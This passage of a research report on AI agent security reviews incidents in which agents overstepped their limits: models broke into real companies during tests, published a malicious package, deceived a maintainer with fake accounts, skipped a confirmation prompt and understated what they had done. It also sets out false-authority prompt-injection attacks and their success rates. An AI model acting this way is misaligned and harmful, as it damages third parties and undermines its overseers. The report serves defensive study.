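In another case, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused his requests. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there, and accepted him as the owner based on the name and the tone of his messages. At his request, it deleted the files that contained its memory, tool settings and character. He was also able to rename it and reassign administrative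 access.

The agent made the right check the first time but not the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, so it is available in every channel. They acknowledge that this is harder when an agent works across several services with no common ID. The model could also still fail to compare the owner's ID with the sender's, a check that ordinary software could do more reliably.

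After the two-week study ended, another researcher impersonated the owner in the same way and reported a fake emergency. Ash emailed its contacts an accusation against a named person, and within minutes several recipients were asking about it. The attack harmed the recipients as well as the agent's owner, and it would have harmed the accused man if he had been real.

Some agents leaked information without being taken over. One refused to give an outsider the social security number in an email, but disclosed it, along with bank details, when asked for the whole email. Ash gave the same outsider, who claimed to be in a hurry, a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine. The agents seem to have judged whether a request looked harmful more readily than whether the person was entitled to the answer. They did better when the harm was obvious, for example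 by refusing to help forge an email.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) applies these findings to nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company where Maiti was responsible for trust. An audit found 12 access keys exposed in one agent's configuration, so an outsider who took over that agent could have reached other services. The company's new design keeps such keys away from the agents, limits which addresses they can contact, and labels outside content as untrusted. Maiti says the design covers all eleven attack patterns from the experiment, based on matching each pattern with a control.

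## What happens when the context is wrong and nobody is attacking?

An operator can also mislead its own agent by accident. Anthropic mistakenly told Claude models in security tests that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic found these cases because of an incident at a competitor. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, explain that investigators traced the intrusion mainly to the pursuit of a score, not to a false briefing. The agents had found a shortcut to the test's answers and were trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that their results would look legitimate.

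Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have got online, and found three incidents spread over six runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had provided the tests, which were capture-the-flag exercises in which the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions set no limit on where the model could look. Anthropic ran the tests without its usual classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, but the models still had their safety training.

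In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

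In its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read a document that told new developers to install a certain Python package. Nobody had registered a package with that name on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one there. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

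The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes these all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then abandoned that judgment, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

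The remaining incident involved the unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets. The model lost its assigned target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. It tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was a sealed replica. It then broke into neighbouring systems, which it took for other contestants' targets. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

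In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a hopeful sign because the newest of the three models had behaved best. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends.

Two months later, Anthropic published a longer, less reassuring assessment. The company's first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but misconfigured tests from the same partner had gone unnoticed for about six months.

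Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI disclosed in August that a misconfigured Irregular test had also given its models access to the public internet, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. The article treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not as four independent model failures. A shared supplier explains why the connections were open, but not why the models reacted so differently once online.

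### Did the models believe the briefing?

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models believed the internet was a simulation. It relied heavily on their written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet that way. In September, the company said it should have avoided such strong claims.

To test the belief, Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the history. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task. The gap was smaller for the research model, which treated 31% of the evidence as real while testing the internet, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

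Anthropic also reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing what they saw.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
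| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope just before its next action | It stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped 40% of the time |
| Research model | None, starting where it had recognised the real company | It backed off within ten actions 5.5% of the time |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the environment was real | It always backed off |
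| Opus 4.7 | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It attacked much less often |

The most worrying result came from adding stronger signs that the target was real. In reruns starting just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, these signs raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, with or without them. Correcting an agent's context therefore doesn't help much if the agent notices the correction and carries on.

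Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It already knew the company was real, so more evidence of that would have added nothing. But it assumed it had permission, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the site. Its behaviour did change when it was given evidence about what it had been authorised to do.

The research model's 5.5% chance of stopping weakens the hopeful interpretation from July, which was based on a single run. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping can add up over a long task. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if its decisions depend on each other, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

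Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpret evidence in ways that justify what they are already doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm. It still can't say whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's activations found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

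These experiments are limited because the reruns start partway through a transcript, so the model may partly be continuing the harmful behaviour already there. Anthropic also relied heavily on other language models to grade the results, and it is judging its own products. It has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for a separate investigation. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is not the result of that investigation and covers the company's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

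Newer models did better in a simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it's hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

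Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. The incident did not depend on a false claim about internet access. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

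Mythos 5 took 17 of these out-of-task actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words related to its challenge and chose a project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the task, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). The agent submitted malicious code to the project, used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, and planted a prompt injection for other people's coding agents. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. A few minutes later, it had a second fake account back the denial so that the support would look independent. The maintainer refused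 the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how much it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The deception doesn't settle this, because an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise would still have had to fool him to succeed.

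In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage models to break rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt explains only part of the misbehavior.

AISI had also not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) or to keep their attacks off the open internet, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. Willison finds it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. These conditions clearly made the attacks possible, but AISI found no such action in 112 of the 122 runs.

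### An installation that nobody ordered

An agent can also take an unauthorised action after reading ordinary, truthful material. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six agents for its daily work. The main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a software tool immediately. A second agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the main agent's work, objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

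Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread's author had written it for human developers and did not intend to manipulate an agent. When the head of the laboratory asked for insights from the day, the agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem in the laboratory's software. He replied "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The agent answered that it would install the tool with his approval, and began in the same turn.

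The first attempt stopped at a prompt that required confirmation, so the agent repeated the command with an option that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 skills and overwrote the registry that listed the agent's original 17. The agent then installed a system-wide package and tried a command that needed administrator rights, but the machine blocked that command. About twelve minutes after the conversation began, the head of the laboratory noticed and told the agent to stop. In a routine check the next day, the reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide package but missed the 107 skills and the damaged registry. A forensic review found both problems days later.

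Cuadros and Maiga call the pattern "ambient persuasion", a provisional label for cases where harmless content precedes an action that nobody requested. They don't claim that the thread caused the installation. The agent already favoured the tool, had unrestricted command-line access, and had been told both to ask when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". It might have done the same without the thread. One way to find out would be to repeat the situation many times with and without it.

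A single case like this can show that a failure is possible and which controls didn't prevent it, but not how common the failure is or whether another model would have behaved the same way. Here the stand-down was only a message in the agent's context, and nothing in the software enforced it. Another limitation is that Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the incident, although the main facts come from the system's logs.

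The agent's explanations were of limited use. It first reported the episode as a technical failure caused by a missing component, and described a breach of policy only under structured questioning.

Lu and Bengio cite another everyday case, which ABC News reported in Australia. A user asked his OpenClaw agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the list. The user immediately asked the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't.

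### A rule for evidence that contradicts the briefing

Lu and Bengio count it as a failure when an agent continues without pausing for human review after evidence suggests that its environment, target or authority differs from what its instructions assumed. Suppose the operator of a network scan types the wrong range of addresses, and the first machine that responds displays another company's name. The agent should stop testing that machine and ask the operator about it.

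The rule should depend on what the action would do if the briefing were false, even when the agent thinks the briefing is probably true. In one of Anthropic's reruns, a questioner asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Even if 5% had been a fair estimate, one in twenty such actions would have hit a real target, whereas pausing would have delayed a test.

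Contradictory evidence should only make an agent more cautious, never expand its task. Otherwise, an outsider could plant a document saying that the operator had given the wrong range and that the right one was larger. Under this rule, the outsider could still stop a legitimate job, but that is usually less harmful than a break-in.

An agent also needs a legitimate way to stop. In another set of reruns, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model stopped within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Without that option, it had looked for other targets.

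The model can't be the only judge of whether the rule applies, because biased reasoning affects this judgement. The same reasoning can also mislead a second judge. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A checker that sees the tool results without the agent's account of them might do better, as the fresh copies of Mythos 5 did. But it might also mistake realistic simulations for real systems, so a developer would have to measure its false alarms first.

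One reply is that none of this would matter if companies configured their systems properly. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. For a sealed exercise, isolation is the better safeguard because it works whether or not the model's context is correct. The Cincinnati case supports the same point, since the block on administrator commands held after the written instructions failed.

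People make configuration mistakes too. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the tests were offline, and nobody checked the connection carefully enough to find out otherwise. A clearer prompt is also a weak substitute for isolation. Anthropic suggested in July that stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But in its later reruns, a reminder of scope lost much of its effect within three turns, and the original runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

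Many agents also can't do their jobs in isolation. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, and a consultant's agent has to reach the client's real network. A firewall can confine that agent to a list of approved addresses, but if the operator enters another company's addresses by mistake, the firewall will let the agent through to them. The agent may then be the first to see any sign of the error.

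## Can an agent tell true context from false?

An agent that must stop when evidence contradicts its briefing first has to decide which evidence to believe, and a competent liar supplies evidence that fits his story. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no agent can always decide correctly, because some false claims look exactly like true ones when it has to act. They support this with a theory of privacy, experiments mostly on email assistants, and a short proof. The proof holds only if some claims remain uncheckable, so how much it matters in practice depends largely on how often an agent can check what it reads.

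### A theory of privacy, extended to actions

Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory, called contextual integrity, in 2004. She holds that whether someone may pass on a piece of information depends on the norms of the setting, not only on its content. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to the specialist who will treat her, but sending it to her employer breaks the norms of medicine.

Each norm has five parameters, which the table applies to the doctor's referral and to the network scan.

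| Parameter | Medical referral | Network scan |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The doctor | Whoever wrote the request, which may be the user or a stranger whose document the agent read |
| Receiver | The specialist | Whoever gets the list of weaknesses |
| Subject | The patient | The owner of the network |
| Information type | A diagnosis | The scan and its results |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | With the owner's agreement |

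Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosing information to taking action. They treat an agent's action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whatever the action affects. The transmission principle corresponds to the delegation.

Many attacks supply a false value for one parameter, chosen so that the action would be proper if the value were true. For example, text that imitates the user's messages falsifies the sender, and an invented contract falsifies the transmission principle.

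An agent can also get all five parameters right and still misjudge whether the action is legitimate. Nissenbaum allowed that a new practice may break an old norm yet be acceptable, depending on how it affects people's interests, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the setting. An attacker can exploit this kind of judgement by writing, for example, that an important client has been waiting for days and that the user will lose the account unless someone confirms a meeting. If that's true, a prompt confirmation serves the user.

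This way of looking at attacks explains why the usual distinction between instructions and data is too crude. Suppose someone requests a travel refund by email and says that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval isn't an instruction, but the request's legitimacy depends on whether it is true. A defence that prevents outside content from influencing the agent would stop a fraudulent request, but it would also make the agent ignore genuine approvals. Instructions from outside can also be legitimate. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a tool result that requires a code from the user's inbox to confirm a request.

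### Two emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one version, the clause claims authority, for example by citing a policy that allows the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. In the neutral version, it may just say that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains typical injection phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

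They first gave all 8,400 emails to Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two of Meta's classifiers for detecting prompt injection. They measured the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random email of the kind it should catch than to a random email of the other kind. A perfect classifier gets 1, and tossing a coin gets 0.5. Prompt Guard got 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59.

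These scores are not so surprising, because the emails were deliberately written without the words that such classifiers learn to detect. The classifiers also read only the emails, which don't show what the user has actually permitted, so they couldn't check whether a claim of permission was false. A classifier that also read the user's instructions might do better.

The next experiment tested two models as email assistants with a tool for sending messages. Llama 3.3 70B is an openly available model from Meta, and SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama that researchers trained further to resist prompt injection. Half of the user requests, such as those for a summary, only allowed the model to read. The other half also allowed it to reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email. Ideally, a model would never send one when it was only allowed to read, and would almost always send one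 when it was allowed to reply.

| Model | Reading only, neutral email | Reading only, claimed authority | Replies allowed, neutral email | Replies allowed, claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false claim of authority added only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. Both models failed mostly because they often sent a reply when the user had only asked them to read. The neutral emails also invited replies, so they weren't free of outside influence, but their senders had no right to give the assistant work.

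SecAlign did much worse than the model it was built from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have targeted only the usual wording of injections, or assumed a simpler situation in which outside text never justifies an action. Neither explanation clearly accounts for the model sending more emails than before. The comparison involves only one trained model, so it shows that training against injection can make this problem worse, but not that it usually does.

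The training also made the model less likely to warn users about attacks, so they may not learn that someone is targeting them. In a separate test with 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent the email that the attacker wanted. But the user had also asked for a warning about suspicious content, and Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections while SecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

### An attacker who learns from each refusal

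Stronger models resisted the fixed emails well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in only 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then ran an adaptive attack, in which a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 wrote the emails and a third model read the target's responses and advised the attacker on what to change. They ran three separate series of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and the first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

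The most common method was false provenance. The attacker invented an earlier message in which the user gave permission, and the target treated it as the user's own words. In one run, the user had asked only for a summary of messages about staff training. When an outsider claimed that her assistant already had clearance, the target noticed and warned her. When the attacker attributed the permission to the user herself, the target believed it but didn't send anything. In a later attempt, it held back because the permission seemed too general for a formal record. It sent a reply once the invented permission covered that kind of message.

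Comparing the permission with the action was sensible, and it would help when someone stretches a real permission too far. It didn't help here because the attacker wrote both the permission and the request and could make them match.

The emails also worked on models the attacker had never practised on. Without further revision, the best emails fooled Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

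Several features of the test favoured the attacker. He had the target's standing instructions, and the advice he received was based on replies that a real outsider would not usually see. Those instructions also told the target to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. The actions were mostly routine confirmations, and a model might be stricter about a bank transfer.

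The counting rule also matters, because a scenario counted as a success if any of up to 45 attempts worked. For comparison, Gray Swan reports a contest in which people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, an attacker with 45 attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time, compared with about 20% if the chance were 0.5%. Most of the gap between the two studies could therefore come from counting scenarios instead of attempts, but that can't explain why the first email worked so often. Gray Swan's contestants also had a harder task, since they had to hide the harmful action from the user as well as cause it.

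In another version of the attack, the attacking model was supposed to argue only from the user's interests, such as the harm a delay would do, and not invent any permission. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't consider the figure reliable, because the attacking model sometimes broke the rule and claimed the user had agreed.

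### Failures that need no attacker

Agents also misjudge what they have been authorized to do, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. One experiment tested the effect of earlier legitimate requests in 300 scenarios across email, programming, project management and finance. The user first allowed the agent to handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, without listing what this excluded. The colleague later asked for something outside that permission, often a destructive action or the disclosure of private data.

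When this was the colleague's first request, Sonnet 4.6 carried it out 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the colleague had already made one to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of the permitted requests, so they hadn't simply become less willing to act. The earlier requests apparently helped them better understand what the user had meant.

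An operator could use this by giving a new agent examples of permitted work before it starts. However, an attacker who takes part in those early exchanges could teach the agent too broad an idea of its job, much as in a gradual shift. The experiment tested only honest histories.

Another experiment mixed authorised and unauthorised requests in the same email. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded a message from someone outside the company and asked for two things. One was an internal task the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker. The other was a message to the outsider that the user had not authorised, such as a commitment to a supplier. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. The agents seem to have treated permission for the internal task as permission for the message because both requests came in the same email.

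The researchers then told the agent explicitly that messages to outsiders needed the user's approval. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped sending them entirely, and GPT-5.2 sent them in only 12% of the scenarios. One sentence from the user could therefore have prevented nearly all of this harm. The result also suggests that the original failure was partly due to an ambiguous instruction, since a new human assistant might have made the same mistake.

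Stating a limit helps less when something else in the context encourages the agent to break it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes tests in which agents had legitimate access to private data and were put under varying pressure to use it in prohibited ways. The agents broke an explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions.

### Why no policy can get both cases right

Better models might avoid all these failures. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also make an argument that doesn't depend on how good the model is.

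Suppose a man tells an agent that a company has hired him to test its network, and he attaches a contract. In the honest state, the company has hired him and the contract is real, so scanning the network is right. In the dishonest state, nobody has hired him and the contract is a forgery that looks just like the real one, so scanning is wrong. If the agent can't contact the company or check the contract, everything it observes is the same in both states, including its memory, the conversation and the results of any other checks.

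An agent can only base its decision on what it observes. If it scans with probability *p* in the honest state, it must therefore also scan with probability *p* in the dishonest state. In the dishonest state, the chance that it helps an attacker is *p*. In the honest state, the chance that it wrongly refuses is 1 − *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1:

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. An agent that follows a fixed rule has a *p* of either 0 or 1, so it gets one of the two states wrong every time. A more intelligent model would face the same choice, because reasoning can't recover information that isn't there.

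The argument depends on the two states looking the same to the agent, so there must be some claim the agent can't check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't prove that such a pair exists in every deployment. That depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control, and which norm applies. If the agent could phone the company and get an honest answer, the two states would look different and the theorem would no longer apply. In their abstract, they go further than the theorem and claim that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate. They also predict that such ambiguity will become more common as agents become more autonomous.

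In practice, forgeries are often imperfect. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, independently proved a more general result that covers this. They considered any system that decides from text alone, without separate information about who wrote which part. Such a system can accept genuine records more often than forged ones only to the extent that the two kinds of text differ. In symbols:

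*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ TV

Here the terms on the left are the probabilities that the system accepts each kind of record. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose the distance is 0.3. A system that accepts 95% of genuine records must then accept at least 65% of forged ones. If the forger copies the format and typical contents of genuine records perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts both kinds equally often, as in the simpler argument.

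Fei and colleagues found this weakness in a type of safeguard that is otherwise quite robust. Before an agent uses any tools, a separate program reads the user's request and lists the permitted actions. The program relies on the request being the user's own words. But when a conversation gets too long, Claude Code and Codex can replace the earlier part with a model-written summary. In all 1,108 automatic replacements the researchers recorded, the summary appeared as a user message. The safeguard could then treat an outsider's statement in the summary as the user's.

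In one test, the user had said whom to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different account number as an ordinary fact. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, the safeguard allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model making the list, and 59% with another. It never allowed this when it worked from the user's original words. The strong models that wrote the summaries usually marked injected instructions as suspicious, but rarely marked an injected account number, because it looked like any other.

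This error was avoidable because the harness had a record of who wrote each message before it created the summary. Fei and colleagues fixed it by authenticating the user's messages on arrival and giving the safeguard only those messages. With the fix, none of the attacker's actions succeeded in 40 test episodes. The fix doesn't help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account an invoice names. A real invoice and a forged one may arrive the same way, so the limit still applies unless someone authenticates the invoice's source.

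### What a check would be worth

The theorem covers error rates, but not how common liars are or how much harm each mistake does. To compare policies, suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests that claim permission, of which 950 are truthful and 50 come from attackers whose claims look exactly the same.

Suppose 950 honest users and 50 attackers each send a request, and the agent can't tell them apart. If it acts on 90% of the requests, it serves 855 honest users, blocks the other 95, and helps 45 attackers.

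Now suppose the agent has a check that confirms 80% of true claims and never confirms a false one. The check might miss an honest user whose permission came from someone who keeps no records. If the agent acts only on confirmed claims, it serves 760 of the 950 honest users, blocks the other 190 and helps no attackers.

| Policy | Honest users served | Honest users blocked | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|---|
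| Act on 90% of all claims | 855 | 95 | 45 |
| Act only on confirmed claims | 760 | 190 | 0 |
| Act on confirmed claims and half of the rest | 855 | 95 | 25 |

Compared with acting on 90% of all claims, the strict policy blocks 95 more honest users and stops 45 attacks. It is better if helping one attacker does more harm than blocking about two honest users. This is probably the case for network attacks but not for replies about a training course, so an operator could reasonably use different policies for different actions.

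The last row shows that a check helps even if the agent sometimes acts on unconfirmed claims. After confirming 760 claims, the agent has 240 left, of which 190 are honest. If it acts on half of the 240, it serves as many honest users as under the first policy but helps 20 fewer attackers. The theorem now applies only to those 240 claims.

The unconfirmed claims also become more suspicious. Attackers made 5% of the original requests, but they made about 21% of the 240 that the check didn't confirm. An agent that trusted an unverified claim before the check existed may have good reason to refuse the same claim afterwards.

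The unverified policies would do worse against real attackers than the table shows, because real attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being refused, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Acting at random on unconfirmed claims is therefore a poor policy unless the agent remembers earlier refusals.

### How many claims can an agent check?

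The impossibility argument matters most where many important claims are uncheckable. The adaptive email attack doesn't measure how often that happens. The invented messages were false statements about what the user had written, which a real email system could check against the user's sent mail. The harness also had data showing that the text came from an email and not from a user instruction. In those 150 scenarios, a rule that allowed sending only on the user's direct instructions would have stopped every attack without blocking anything legitimate. In other work, the same rule would block legitimate actions, such as when a colleague forwards an approval that the user really did give.

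Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, are more optimistic about the trade-off. They argue that it arises because defences ignore context. A request to delete a file may be routine cleanup or sabotage, and a defence that checks only the request has to treat both the same. In their framework, an action is secure if it serves an authorised objective that comes from the user's task, follows instructions from an authenticated source, and moves no information across a boundary it shouldn't cross. A defence that checks all of this could permit the cleanup and stop the sabotage.

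But Siu and colleagues assume "oracles", idealised functions that reveal which input caused an action, where that input came from, and what purpose the agent is pursuing. They acknowledge that perfect oracles may not exist in practice, because someone would have to infer some of this from the workings of a neural network. Their framework is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because an agent can tell the honest state from the dishonest one if and only if it has enough reliable information. How much of that information real systems can get is still disputed.

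Some facts are much easier to check than others. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* distinguishes whether an action follows the rules from whether it is what the user wanted. Software can tell definitively whether a payment stays within a budget. The user's wishes are harder to establish, and the paper cites an argument that verifying an agent's behaviour against this kind of property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure could give a correct answer in every case. Useful checks would still be possible in many cases, but claims about intentions will probably remain uncheckable the longest.

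A check also has to be outside the agent's control. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) describes an agent in an office system that needed an approval token, a piece of data meant to show that someone had approved an operation. The agent treated getting the token as a routine step in its task. It requested one from the approval service and used it to get past the document service. The token was valid in form, but it didn't establish that anyone had considered this particular operation.

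The result of a check must also reach the decision in a form that others can't forge. In Hu's tests of monitors, it made little difference whether a note called an action verified or only authorised. Llama-3.1-8B approved 60.9% of risky actions with the first note and 60.1% with the second. Anyone who can write to the context can also type "verified", so ordinary software should enforce the result.

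An operator can also accept that some false claims will get through and limit the damage they do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends asking how much authority untrusted content can trigger, as well as whether a filter can block it. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how often the agent makes mistakes, not how much harm each one does. *ARGUS* (2026) tries to reduce the number of mistakes by checking whether a complete chain of harmless causes supports each action that changes something. It reports a better balance between security and usefulness than existing defences achieved on tasks where the right action depends on information the agent discovers along the way.

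### Would it be enough to ask the user?

The most obvious check for an email assistant is to ask the user whether he gave permission. He knows what he wrote, so an honest answer would reveal a forged message. The main email attack excluded this option, and its 96.7% success rate might have been much lower otherwise.

Asking the user only works if the agent recognises that it should ask. In the version of the attack that relied on the user's interests, the standing instructions told the target to check with the user when it was unclear whether to send. GPT-5.2 still sent many unauthorised replies, because the attacker had made sending seem clearly appropriate. Software that requires confirmation for every message would avoid this problem but would also interrupt the user for messages he had already authorised.

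The user must also see an accurate description of what he is approving. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses Tamarin, a program that looks for flaws in security protocols, to examine approval systems for agents. In one design, the agent writes the explanation that appears on the user's screen. Tamarin found an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice while the actual transaction pays 500 to an attacker. The user approves the description, but his digital signature applies to the real payment, so the record would prove that he approved a transaction he never saw. This result shows why a signature alone isn't enough, but it comes from a formal model and doesn't show how often people would miss such a difference.

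An agent can also misread a user's answer, as happened with "continué" at the Cincinnati laboratory. A question that named the action and required a specific answer would have been safer.

No form of confirmation from the user helps when the user is lying, as GTG-1002's operators were, or is mistaken. The agent then has to ask someone who knows the fact and has no reason to lie. For a network scan, that person is the network's owner.

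### From test emails to other work

The email experiments are artificial in several ways. Language models wrote the emails, and in the adaptive test the same model was both attacker and target, which may have made its stories unusually persuasive. This is less of a concern because the same emails also worked on OpenAI's and Google's models. The researchers also decided in advance which actions were appropriate, whereas real colleagues often disagree about what an assistant may do on someone's behalf. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and add that real users delegate work more vaguely than their scenarios assume.

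Other studies have found the same kind of failure in different settings, although none repeats the email experiments. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested injections in long documents, including papers submitted for review. Injected text that claimed to come from an authority, such as a conference's organisers, worked better than the older hand-written methods tested. Hu added unsupported claims of authorisation to unsafe actions from ATBench, an existing test of agents, and the average approval rate across nine models rose from 53.0% to 73.5%.

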